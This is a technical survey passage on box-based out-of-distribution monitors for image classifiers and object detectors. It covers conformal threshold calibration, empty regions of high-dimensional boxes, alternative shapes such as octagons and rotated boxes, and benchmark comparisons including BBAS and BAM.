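Split conformal calibration sets the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate α without assuming a distribution. It uses $n$ in-distribution inputs that neither trained the network nor helped to build the boxes:

1. Compute the anomaly score of each held-out input.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
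4. Reject a new input if its score is higher.

With 999 held-out scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If a new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the last 50, so the false alarm rate is 5%. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the same argument for robot controllers and notes that rounding the position to a whole number lowers the rate by less than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out scores. Exceedance counts are whole numbers, so many scores can tie, and ties may lower the rate further.

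The "+1" matters for small samples. With 20 scores, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th smallest, and a new score exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest, which lowers the probability to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected quantile and so calls its error level approximate. A 5% rate requires at least 19 held-out inputs, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

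A false alarm rate per image can be the wrong target for a camera that runs continuously. At ten images per second, a 5% rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. The robot study takes the highest score from each successful episode and calibrates on those scores, which limits the share of successful episodes with any false alarm. A driving monitor could apply the same rule to whole journeys.

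### What calibration leaves unguaranteed

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all inputs. If one class makes up 10% of the images and has a false alarm rate of 32%, while the others have a rate of 2%, the overall rate is still 5%. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (2026), which calibrates fast approximations of fusion-plasma calculations, addresses a similar problem by setting a separate threshold for each range of predictions. A classifier could have one threshold for each predicted class, but each would be set from fewer held-out inputs.

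The false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 scores and the 950th smallest as the threshold, the true rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%, and it is above 5% almost half the time. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a stricter method by Tong and others, which also selects a score by its position but can keep the rate below 5% with high probability. Using the 961st smallest of the same 999 scores gives about 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, and lowers the average rate to 3.9%.

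Both rules require the held-out and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. A new camera or a change of season can violate this. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) assumes exchangeability for particle-detector data recorded weeks apart, and tests that assumption by measuring the false alarm rate on later data known to be clean.

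If the designer can estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, weighting the held-out scores accordingly can restore the guarantee, but only if the held-out data contain comparable inputs. Otherwise, the method returns an infinitely wide interval, which the plasma study describes as the correct answer. For a box monitor, the equivalent is an infinite threshold that accepts everything.

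Most importantly, calibration does not control how often novel inputs go undetected. A program that ignored the image and rejected 5% of inputs at random would meet the target. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the same limitation for its failure detector. Its calibration guarantees neither that the detector finds failures nor that it avoids false alarms when a robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. Such guarantees would require failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs.

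### Outliers

A single mislabelled or corrupted image can set a bound, and later data will never tighten it. A box with 512 coordinates has 1,024 bounds, so up to 1,024 different images can each determine one. Clustering sometimes limits the damage by putting an outlying vector in its own cluster, where its box is a single point.

Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest that designers may discard images that the network classified with low confidence, as well as misclassified ones. This removes some noise but also some difficult, correctly labelled images, so the boxes will be more likely to reject similar images in operation. Calibration can correct the overall false alarm rate if the designer keeps difficult images in the held-out set, but the false alarms will still fall disproportionately on difficult images.

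### Updating the boxes in operation

A box can easily grow to include a newly labelled vector, but Wu and colleagues listed updates during operation as future work in 2021. Lukina and colleagues had already tested a way to adjust the monitor in an experiment with a simulated expert.

Their monitor does not react to every false alarm. It adapts only when its precision falls below 90%, and then moves the cluster centres to reflect the new data and raises the distance threshold of the class. If the false alarm had distance $D$ and the current threshold is $t$, the new threshold is

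$$t + (D-t)\,\frac{s^*}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of collected samples of the class and $s^*$ is a fixed number, normally 5% of the average class size in the initial data. For MNIST, $s^*$ is about 300. With that value and 600 collected samples, a false alarm at distance 1.4 raises a threshold of 1 to 1.2. As more samples accumulate, each false alarm changes the threshold less. With only 150 samples, the same false alarm would raise the threshold to 1.8, well above the distance of the input that caused the change.

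The expert labels only inputs that trigger a warning, so the monitor can be corrected for false alarms but not for the novelties it misses. This may explain why the network learned fewer classes with the adaptive monitor than with the plain boxes, even though the adaptive monitor was more precise. On EMNIST, the network learned 42 of the 47 classes with the adaptive monitor and all 47 with the plain boxes. On the traffic signs, it learned 37 and 38 of the 43 classes, respectively. Adapting the MNIST monitor took 39 seconds on average, and rebuilding it after the network had learned new classes took 59 seconds, while retraining the network took 26 seconds.

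In a 2023 extended version, with Konstantin Kueffner as first author, Lukina and colleagues added a procedure that retrains the network itself offline so that the monitor detects novelties better. They report that this does not reduce the network's classification performance.

A monitor can also adjust its threshold without labels, by raising it after each alarm and lowering it slightly after each accepted input. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this rule keeps the false alarm rate on target even if the data change, but cannot distinguish harmless changes from faults. If a fault permanently raises all scores by $h$ and the step size is η, the monitor issues about $h/\eta$ extra alarms before its threshold has fully adjusted. With $h = 1$ and η = 0.05, it issues about 20 extra alarms, and then the alarm rate looks normal again although the fault remains.

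Expert labels prevent part of this problem, because they keep inputs from a new class out of the accepted region of an existing class. They do not help when a camera slowly deteriorates while the network's predictions remain correct, because each alarm is then labelled false and widens the accepted region a little further.

Any change to the boxes invalidates the old calibration. The designer then has to rescore the held-out inputs without using them to enlarge the boxes, since an input used to enlarge its class's box would lie inside it and always score zero for that class.

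## Empty space inside high-dimensional boxes

A box limits each coordinate separately, so it cannot represent a relation between two of them. Suppose two neurons both respond to the size of an object. In training, their activations range from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1. The feature vectors form a narrow band along the diagonal of a square. The smallest box containing them is the whole square, although the band fills only 19% of it. In the upper-left and lower-right corners, one neuron is strongly active and the other is nearly inactive. No training vector lies there, but the monitor would accept (0.05, 0.95).

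In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use a similar picture to explain why checking neurons one at a time is not enough. Their OOD vector lies within the familiar range of each neuron but outside the slanted ellipse that the familiar vectors form. Clustering can cut such a band into shorter pieces with smaller boxes, but each box still has empty corners.

The empty share of the box grows quickly with the number of related neurons. If ten activations each range from 0 to 1 and always stay within 0.1 of one another, the vectors they can form fill about nine billionths of the box's volume.

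### Volume and corners in many dimensions

A box can be mostly empty even if its features are uncorrelated. Suppose the familiar vectors form a round cloud, and compare a ball with the smallest cube around it. In $d$ dimensions, the ball fills a share of the cube equal to

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Corners of the cube |
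|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 million |
| 40 | 3.3 × 10⁻²¹ | about 1.1 trillion |

The largest ball that fits inside a $d$-dimensional cube touches the centre of every face, but the corners are $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the cube's centre as the faces are. In 40 dimensions, they are about 6.3 times as far.

A more realistic case has 5,000 vectors with 40 independent Gaussian features. The tightest box around them extends about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. A typical vector lies 6.3 standard deviations from the centre, compared with about 23 for a corner of the box. A vector reaches a corner only if all 40 features take extreme values at once.

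Empty space inside a box matters when features depend on one another or when extreme values are rare, and both are likely in a trained network. If the features were independent and spread evenly over their ranges, every combination of values would be equally likely, and the gaps between training vectors would only reflect a small sample, even in high dimension.

### Whether inputs reach the empty space

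The fraction of a box that is empty need not predict the rate of missed novelties, because there is no reason to expect novel inputs to be spread evenly over the box. Some combinations of activations may be impossible. If two neurons have identical weights, their activations are always equal, so no image can reach the two empty corners. If the correlation comes from the training images instead, for example because wheels and windows usually appear together, an unusual image can break it, but the training vectors look the same in both cases.

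Whether the empty space causes errors can be tested by collecting the OOD inputs that the boxes accept and measuring how far each lies from the nearest training vector. If they lie as close as new in-distribution inputs do, the network has mapped them onto ordinary features, and no tighter shape can separate them. If they lie much farther away, the boxes are too loose.

A designer can also try to construct an input whose features fall in a chosen empty region. Finding one proves that the region is reachable, although the input may not resemble a real camera image. A failed search is only weak evidence that the region is unreachable, because it may have missed a suitable input.

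Only an exhaustive analysis can show that no input reaches the region. For fully connected ReLU networks, Yahiaoui and colleagues describe the inputs that land in a box as a union of convex pieces, and within each piece every neuron is either always on or always off. If $n$ of the bounded values can fall on either side of zero, there can be up to $2^n$ pieces. A program could check each piece by solving linear inequalities, but 40 such values allow up to 1.1 trillion pieces.

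### Searching for unsupported corners

*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2022) presents a way to find the box corners that lie far from all training data. It defines the in-distribution region as a union of boxes that contains every training vector. Each face must lie within a small buffer δ of some training value. The detector rejects an input if no box contains its vector. The formula for this rule in the preliminaries appears to be misprinted, since it rejects an input if some box contains its vector, but the next sentence states the rule correctly.

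In this paper, a corner is a small region that covers either the lowest δ or the highest δ of the box's range in each coordinate. A corner is supported if at least one training vector lies in it, and unsupported otherwise. With $k$ boxes and $d$ coordinates, there are $k \cdot 2^d$ corners. Each training vector can support at most one corner of a given box, so the 60,000 MNIST images support at most one in 18 million corners of a 40-dimensional box.

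The method first turns each feature vector into a string of bits, with φ bits per coordinate. A value in the lower edge interval becomes all zeros, and a value in the upper edge interval becomes all ones. The method divides the range between them into φ − 1 equal intervals and gives higher intervals more ones. With three bits, the codes from bottom to top are 000, 001, 011 and 111.

The codes of neighbouring intervals always differ in exactly one bit. The Hamming distance between two strings, the number of bits in which they differ, therefore equals the number of interval borders separating the two vectors, summed over all coordinates. Ordinary binary numbering would not work as well, because the neighbouring numbers 01 and 10 differ in two bits.

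One of the boxes that Cheng and colleagues use as an illustration is [0, 1] × [2, 3], with δ = 0.15 and five training vectors. With three bits per coordinate, the two middle intervals are each 0.35 wide, and the vectors have these strings:

| Training vector | String | Distance to 000000 | Distance to 111111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2.9) | 000111 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.3, 2.6) | 001011 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.6, 2.3) | 011001 | 3 | 3 |
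| (0.8, 2.8) | 011011 | 4 | 2 |
| (0.9, 2.1) | 111000 | 3 | 3 |

The four corners have the strings 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The first and last training vectors support 000111 and 111000, which leaves the lower-left corner (000000) and the upper-right corner (111111) unsupported. The upper-right corner is two steps from (0.8, 2.8). If the designer discards corners within two steps of any training vector, only the lower-left corner remains, so it is the first to test.

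### Storing the strings in a decision diagram

A list of all corners in 40 dimensions would be far too long to process, so the method stores sets of strings in binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts. To check whether a string belongs to a set, a program starts at the top node and reads one bit at a time, following the branch for 0 or 1, until it reaches "yes" or "no". The diagram stays small because it merges identical parts and skips bits that make no difference.

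The diagram for the set of all corners repeats the same five-node pattern for each coordinate. The pattern checks that the coordinate's three bits are equal, then continues to the next coordinate regardless of their value. So 200 nodes describe all 1.1 trillion corners of a 40-dimensional box.

The search has four steps:

1. Build one diagram for the strings of all training vectors and another for all corners.
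2. Subtract the first set from the second, which leaves the unsupported corners.
3. Enlarge the training set by adding every string that differs from one of its members in a single bit. Repeat this Δ times to include all strings within a Hamming distance of Δ.
4. Subtract the enlarged set from the unsupported corners.

The program performs each step on whole diagrams and never lists the corners one by one.

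Training strings are less regular than corners, so their diagram can become large. Its size depends on the order in which the program reads the bits. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In 2019, Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to store on/off patterns for 84 neurons. The corner study succeeded with a layer of the same width, perhaps because it used different software or a better order.

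In many dimensions, the distance filter removes very few corners unless Δ is large. Every coordinate that lies between the two edge intervals adds at least one step to the distance from any corner. A 40-dimensional training vector can therefore be within three steps of a corner only if at least 37 of its coordinates lie in edge intervals, and even then it is that close to at most 80 corners. With Δ = 3, the distance that Cheng and colleagues mention for their experiments, the filter removes fewer than 5 million of the 1.1 trillion corners for MNIST. It does not rank the rest. For future work, Cheng and colleagues suggest estimating probabilities instead of using Hamming distance.

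With several boxes, a corner of one may lie inside another. The method takes the outermost point of each proposed corner and discards the proposal if that point lies more than δ inside another box in every coordinate. This check takes $O(kd)$ time. However, the other box may be just as empty at that point. Because the search covers only corners, it will not find empty regions in a box's interior.

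### Producing images for the corners

To test a network on an unsupported corner, the designer needs an image whose feature vector lies there. Cheng and colleagues tried two approaches.

They first tried to assemble an image from parts. A corner requires some neurons to be near their maximum and others near their minimum, so they looked for the part of an image responsible for each extreme. For individual neurons, they took the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest, then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it. The heat maps were of little use for composing new images. For a 20 km/h traffic sign, the area behind the highest activations overlapped considerably with the area behind the lowest.

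The second approach starts with a training image $x$ of class $y$ and adjusts its pixels to minimise

$$-\lambda \cdot \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lVert v(x) - p \rVert_2.$$

Here $v(x)$ is the feature vector, $p$ is a point in the chosen corner, and CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The first term pushes the network towards a wrong prediction, and the second pulls the feature vector towards the corner. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

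In one published example, the altered image of a 1 landed in the chosen corner, and the network classified it as a 4. A monitor based on that box would have accepted the error. This shows that an image can reach at least one empty corner, but not that ordinary use would produce such an image. The formula has no term that keeps the altered image close to the original or to any natural image.

Cheng and colleagues give examples instead of a success rate. With a small δ, the search often had difficulty reaching a specific corner. They note that the corner may still be reachable, and that only formal verification could determine whether it is.

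### Fine-tuning against overconfidence

Cheng and colleagues could not reliably produce images for the corners, so they fed feature vectors from the corners directly into the later part of the network. They wanted the network to give every class the same probability for these vectors, such as 0.1 for each of ten digits, so that a user would at least see that the prediction is uncertain.

The procedure freezes all layers up to and including the monitored one, so an image produces the same feature vector as before and the existing boxes remain valid. It then trains the later layers on the original feature vectors with their correct labels, and on vectors sampled from unsupported corners, for which the target is equal probabilities for all classes.

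The experiments used the penultimate layers of two networks, with 40 neurons for MNIST and 84 for German traffic signs. For each network, the experiments sampled ten vectors from each of 1,000 unsupported corners. Before fine-tuning, the MNIST network assigned high softmax values to samples from many of the corners. After fine-tuning, the reported average softmax value was 1/10. Accuracy fell from 99.34% to 99.24% on the training images and rose from 98.8% to 98.84%, or by about four images, on the test images.

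The network learned to be uncertain about the corner samples without losing its ability to recognise digits, but these results do not show that it became uncertain about other corners. The reported values appear to be for the same 1,000 corners used for fine-tuning, which are about one in a billion of all the corners. A better test would measure the softmax values on corners left out of the fine-tuning and on real novel images that the boxes accept.

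The retrained part of the network also limits how far the effect can spread. If the penultimate layer feeds directly into the output, only one layer of weighted sums is left to train. If that layer gives two classes equal scores at two points, it gives them equal scores everywhere on the line between those points. For the two correlated neurons at the start of this section, the line between the empty corners passes through the middle of the training data, so a single layer that gives the classes equal scores at both corners must also give them equal scores in the middle.

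The same holds in 40 dimensions for any set of corners that surrounds the training data. Either the 1,000 corners covered only a small part of the box, or the retrained part had more than one layer. A designer would have to monitor an earlier layer and retrain several layers to remove the overconfidence in all directions.

Fine-tuning does not shrink the boxes, so the monitor still accepts vectors in their empty corners, and a second check on the softmax value has to catch them. Cheng and colleagues also propose replacing a box with several that leave out the unrealistic corners already discovered.

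### Octagons

Another remedy is a shape that can express relations between neurons. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, introduced one for program analysis. An octagon bounds sums and differences of pairs of variables as well as each variable alone, through constraints of the form

$$\pm x \pm y \le c.$$

In two dimensions, the shape has at most eight edges. Miné designed it as a compromise between intervals, which take little computation but are imprecise, and general polyhedra, whose memory use in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables.

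For the two correlated neurons, an octagon adds the constraint that $x - y$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1, which removes both empty corners. Octagons fit less tightly if the neurons have different scales. Suppose $y$ always equals $x/2$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. All the vectors lie on a line segment, but the tightest octagon still contains half of the box. Doubling $y$ first would reduce the octagon to the segment, so a designer should rescale the neurons before drawing octagons.

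Octagons also miss relations that involve three or more neurons. Suppose the feature vectors are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each pair of coordinates takes all four combinations of 0 and 1, so bounds on pairs exclude nothing inside the unit cube. The octagon is therefore the entire cube and accepts (1, 1, 1).

An octagon in $d$ dimensions has $2d^2$ bounds, compared with $2d$ for a box. With 40 neurons, that makes 3,200 instead of 80. Checking a vector therefore takes $O(d^2)$ time. (The $O(n^3)$ cost that Miné gives is for operations in program analysis that a monitor does not need.)

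The additional bounds also cause false alarms. A new familiar vector crosses each one with probability $1/(m+1)$ for $m$ training vectors, the same as for a face of a tight box. With 6,000 training vectors and 40 neurons, a new familiar vector violates an average of 0.53 of an octagon's bounds, compared with 0.013 of a box's. Violations tend to occur together, and activations of zero reduce their number, so the octagon would reject fewer than 53% of familiar inputs, but still more than the box would.

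In the Audi study, Cheng and colleagues used a version that requires less computation. They found that boxes were often too large for meaningful proofs, so in some cases they also recorded the minimum and maximum difference between each pair of adjacent neurons in a layer. For 40 neurons, this adds only 78 bounds. The choice of pairs is a weakness because the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so neighbours are no more likely to be correlated than any other two. Choosing the most strongly correlated pairs would require no more computation at run time.

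### The 2019 comparison on MNIST

Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons, balls and boxes in the second-to-last layer on MNIST. They also tested their usual setup, which uses boxes in four layers. This setup detected more novelties than the octagons, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

This is good evidence that boxes are a practical choice but weak evidence about the effect of shape, because three more layers were available for the boxes than for the octagons. A fair test of shape would compare boxes and octagons in the same layer. The study includes that comparison only in a bar chart and draws no conclusion from it in the text.

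### Balls and rotated boxes

A ball has no corners, and checking whether a point lies inside it takes only $O(d)$ time. But a ball has the same radius in every direction, and Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective because neurons have different ranges. If one neuron varies between 0 and 10 and another between 0 and 0.1, a ball wide enough for the first is 100 times too wide for the second.

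Rescaling the neurons solves only part of this problem, because a ball that excludes the box's corners still allows extreme values of single neurons. In the Gaussian example with 40 features, a ball needs a radius of more than 6.3 standard deviations to contain even a typical vector. It then also contains a vector with one feature 6.3 standard deviations from the mean and all the others exactly average. The tight box excludes that vector, since its faces are only about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean.

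A rotated box keeps the flat faces but aligns them with the data. The new axes usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. For the two correlated neurons, one axis runs along the diagonal and the other across it. The rotated box is about 1.41 long and 0.14 wide, so its area is 0.20, slightly more than the band's 0.19.

With 40 neurons, the rotation takes 1,600 multiplications per input, followed by the usual 80 comparisons. Computation therefore grows as $O(d^2)$, as it does for an octagon, but the number of bounds that can cause a false alarm does not increase. However, a violation no longer points to a single neuron, so warnings are harder to interpret.

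Rotation also needs enough data. The vectors in a cluster of 71 can differ in at most 70 directions. In a layer of 512 neurons, a rotated box around such a cluster would have no width in the other 442 directions and would reject practically every new input. To avoid this, a designer could compute one set of axes from all the vectors of a class and draw each cluster's box along those axes.

Neither Henzinger and colleagues nor Yahiaoui and colleagues tested rotated boxes. The closest evidence comes from Mahalanobis detectors, whose ellipsoids also follow correlations. On CIFAR-100, Yahiaoui and colleagues list an AUROC on far-OOD images of 69.39% for the original Mahalanobis detector and 82.92% for a later variant. Their boxes reached 83.48% with the penultimate layer alone. On near-OOD images, the two Mahalanobis detectors reached 58.69% and 80.15%, and the boxes reached 79.62%. The boxes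 ignore correlations within each cluster but performed about as well as the better ellipsoid method. This suggests that following correlations does not guarantee better detection, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape because the methods also compute their scores differently.

### The limit of tightening

The tightest convex shape around a set of vectors is their convex hull, which contains only weighted averages of those vectors. It lacks the empty corners of a box but would make a very poor monitor. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports that new samples almost never fall inside the convex hull of a data set with more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation beyond the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

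A monitor based on the hull of a wide layer would therefore reject nearly every new familiar input, but a tight box around 5,000 vectors with 512 independent coordinates accepts about 81% of them. The box can do this only because it includes space that contains no training vectors. Some of that space is needed to accept new familiar inputs, and a designer cannot tell from the training vectors alone which parts are safe to remove.

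## How well boxes detect unfamiliar inputs

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS in March 2026 on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that supplies trained networks together with familiar and unfamiliar test images. The networks stay frozen, so every detector works with the same classifier for a given data set. The familiar data sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (200 classes) and ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes). The classifier is ResNet-18 for the first three and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

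The far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. Those for ImageNet are of plants, animals and textures, plus assorted photographs from the OpenImage-O collection. The near-OOD data for each CIFAR set are the other CIFAR set and a small version of ImageNet. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO.

The table below gives the AUROC in percent for the exceedance count, with and without weighting by the predicted class probabilities. It compares the count with three kinds of rival:

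- **Mahalanobis** is RMDS, the strongest of the detectors that use the distance to the class means.
- **Nearest neighbours** uses the distance to the closest stored training vectors.
- **Best general method** is the strongest remaining detector in each row. VIM combines the network's outputs with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the familiar data. GEN uses the softmax probabilities, and SCALE rescales internal activations before computing a score.

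| Test | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Best general method | Box count | Weighted box count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 92.20 | 92.96 | 93.48 (VIM) | 94.47 | 94.50 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 82.92 | 82.40 | 81.70 (VIM) | 88.03 | 88.65 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 88.06 | 93.16 | 93.98 (SCALE) | 91.52 | 94.83 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 86.38 | 90.18 | 96.53 (SCALE) | 91.83 | 95.11 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 89.80 | 90.64 | 88.68 (VIM) | 90.67 | 90.74 |
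| CIFAR-100, near | 80.15 | 80.18 | 81.31 (GEN) | 77.45 | 79.96 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 82.57 | 81.57 | 84.84 (SCALE) | 79.91 | 83.58 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 76.99 | 71.10 | 81.36 (SCALE) | 75.54 | 78.60 |

On far-OOD images, the weighted count outperformed nearest neighbours on all four data sets, most on CIFAR-100, by 6.25 points. The weighted exceedance distance gave similar results. It reached 95.13% on ImageNet-1K, where SCALE did better than both box scores.

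On the two ImageNet sets, near-OOD images were much harder to detect than far-OOD images for every method in the table. On ImageNet-1K, the weighted count had an AUROC of 78.60%, which means it gave the familiar image the higher anomaly score in about one in five pairs of familiar and near-OOD images. Its FPR95 was 66.17%, compared with 59.76% for SCALE. Yahiaoui and colleagues code OOD as 1 in their decision rule but do not state which class they treat as positive, so the 66.17% may be either the share of near-OOD images that the detector accepts or the share of familiar images that it rejects. Either error rate is too high for a monitor that has to act on its own.

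### What the weighting contributes

The weighting matters most on near-OOD images. Without it, the box count did worse on three of the four data sets than the simplest baseline, which uses only the largest softmax probability. The baseline scored 80.27% on CIFAR-100, 83.34% on ImageNet-200 and 76.02% on ImageNet-1K. With weighting, the box count did better than the baseline on the two ImageNet sets.

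An image usually lies much farther outside the boxes of other classes than outside those of its predicted class, so its weighted score rises when the network spreads its probability over several classes. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the network's uncertainty, which the plain Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do not use. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not add the same weighting to those methods, so it is unclear how much of the lead on ImageNet is due to the boxes. On the CIFAR far-OOD tests, the unweighted count performed almost as well as the weighted one, so the boxes account for the lead there.

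The weighted score also needs more computation, because it compares each image with the boxes of every class. For CIFAR-100, that means about 2,200 boxes instead of 22. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that the unweighted score takes 0.8 seconds for the whole test set, in addition to 4 seconds for running the network.

### How the averages depend on the data

Each far-OOD figure is an average over several image sets, and the boxes' advantage varies from set to set. On CIFAR-100, the weighted count beat nearest neighbours by 9.3 points on textures and 8.0 on house numbers, but by only 2.0 on photographs of places, where the Mahalanobis method scored 83.40% to the boxes' 81.46%. This variation fits the earlier finding that bounds on convolutional layers mainly detect unusual edges and colours. The average lead would be smaller on a benchmark with more photographs of places and fewer textures.

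The figures for the competing methods come from their own papers and from the OpenOOD leaderboard, and those for SCALE on CIFAR-10 appear inconsistent. Its reported average over the four far-OOD sets is 86.39%, but its results on three of them are 98.72%, 94.97% and 91.74%. SCALE would have to score about 60% on the fourth set, handwritten digits, to produce that average, which is possible but unlikely. The figures may come from different networks. On the three sets with individual results, SCALE averages 95.1% and the weighted count averages 94.4%, so it is uncertain whether the boxes rank first on CIFAR-10.

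### The missing comparison with the original monitor

None of these tests, including those in the appendices, covers the yes-or-no monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, which in effect accepts only inputs with a count of zero. Yahiaoui and colleagues do not report how many familiar images have a count of zero, so their results do not show how a yes-or-no monitor with the same boxes would perform.

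The Gram-matrix detector, which bounds correlations between channels, is the method in the comparison most similar to the original boxes. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 73.36% on far-OOD images and a barely better than chance 51.66% on near-OOD images. It detected house numbers very well, at 95.55%, but scored 46.38% on places, which means that it tended to rate them as more normal than the familiar images. Storing ranges is not enough for good detection, and the choice of values to bound makes a large difference.

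### Results on vision transformers

For the two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, Yahiaoui and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC in percent:

| Method | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near | Swin-T, far | Swin-T, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis (RMDS) | 92.60 | 80.09 | 92.34 | 78.34 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.81 | 74.11 | 89.37 | 71.62 |
| VIM | 92.84 | 77.03 | 93.20 | 75.24 |
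| GEN | 91.35 | 76.30 | 90.98 | 78.97 |
| Box count | 90.46 | 81.97 | 90.76 | 81.31 |
| Weighted box count | 92.02 | 82.33 | 92.98 | 83.02 |

Here the boxes compare best with other methods on near-OOD images, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-100. Even the unweighted count outperformed every other method on these images, so the lead does not depend on the weighting. The lead came mostly from SSB-hard. With ViT-B/16, the weighted count reached 77.07% on that set, compared with 72.87% for RMDS, but the two were almost equal on NINCO. VIM remained slightly ahead on far-OOD images.

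SCALE, the strongest rival on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, has no published results for these transformers. ASH, an earlier method that SCALE builds on, scored 95.74% on far-OOD images with ResNet-50 but 51.56% with ViT-B/16. The boxes did reasonably well on both types of network, which gives a designer who expects to switch between them some reason to prefer boxes. They still made frequent errors on near-OOD images, with an FPR95 of 62.52% on ViT-B/16 and 60.13% on Swin-T.

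### Object detection with BAM

A classifier's monitor produces one result per image, but a street scene can contain both familiar and unfamiliar objects. BAM, the 2024 monitor by Wu and colleagues, therefore checks each detected object separately. It works with the object detector Faster R-CNN. A backbone network turns the image into a map of features, and a second network proposes regions that may contain objects, 1,000 per image in this study. For each region, the detector extracts a fixed-length vector and passes it through two fully connected layers. It then uses the output to compute the object's class and the position of a rectangle around it.

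BAM draws its boxes around the 1,024 activations of the second fully connected layer. These boxes lie in feature space and are unrelated to the rectangles in the image. The training vectors come from detections whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set to maximise the detector's F1 score. Unlike their 2021 monitor, BAM has no second set of boxes for misclassified inputs.

Wu and colleagues compared BAM with VOS, which fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. They argue that the features of a class such as pedestrians can form several clusters, which a single Gaussian represents badly. Unlike BAM, VOS also requires retraining the detector.

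The familiar data were two collections of driving images, BDD100K and KITTI. The OOD images came from three general photo collections, MS-COCO, OpenImages and PASCAL VOC. With three backbones for each driving collection, there were 18 comparisons. The table lists the FPR95, which in this study is the percentage of OOD objects that the monitor accepts. The first figure in each cell is for VOS and the second is for BAM.

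| Familiar data and backbone | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | 48.93 / 37.77 | 41.85 / 31.25 | 53.56 / 47.58 |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | 37.27 / 23.41 | 21.26 / 8.52 | 45.70 / 32.47 |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | 42.91 / 38.87 | 34.16 / 26.74 | 46.77 / 47.70 |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | 15.97 / 3.69 | 7.51 / 1.63 | 19.03 / 5.24 |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | 6.09 / 4.24 | 2.37 / 2.54 | 14.52 / 8.98 |
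| KITTI, RegNetX | 12.52 / 7.48 | 5.46 / 5.07 | 14.87 / 9.88 |

BAM accepted fewer OOD objects than VOS in 16 of the 18 cases. Wu and colleagues write that it was better by more than 10% in 14 cases, but this is true only if the improvement is measured as a share of the VOS figure, so that a drop from 6.09% to 4.24% counts as 30%. BAM was better by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases.

On average, BAM reduced the share of accepted OOD objects from 41.4% to 32.7% on BDD100K, and from 10.9% to 5.4% on KITTI. The choice of backbone could matter more than the choice of monitor. On BDD100K, VOS with ResNet-101 accepted 34.7% of OOD objects on average, fewer than BAM with either of the other two backbones. Both monitors worked better on KITTI, possibly because the detectors were far more accurate there.

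Wu and colleagues do not describe using separate calibration data to enlarge the boxes, so their results are not evidence that BAM would accept 95% of familiar objects on a new drive. This matters less for the comparison with VOS, because FPR95 is measured with both methods set to accept 95% of familiar objects.

The choice between the two fully connected layers made little difference. According to the paper's text, the first layer can give better results on KITTI, but the second does better in four of six cases in the published figures.

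BAM's effect on speed depends on the data set. On KITTI, the average processing time rose from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds, or 0.7%. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes for cars, it rose by 10.5%. The paper's introduction gives only one figure for the overhead, 1.65%.

For detectors that skip region proposals, such as YOLO, Wu and colleagues suggest building one monitor for each cell of the detector's image grid, but each monitor would then have fewer training objects. The same researchers later studied these detectors in *Mitigating hallucinations in YOLO-based object detection models*, which *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites.

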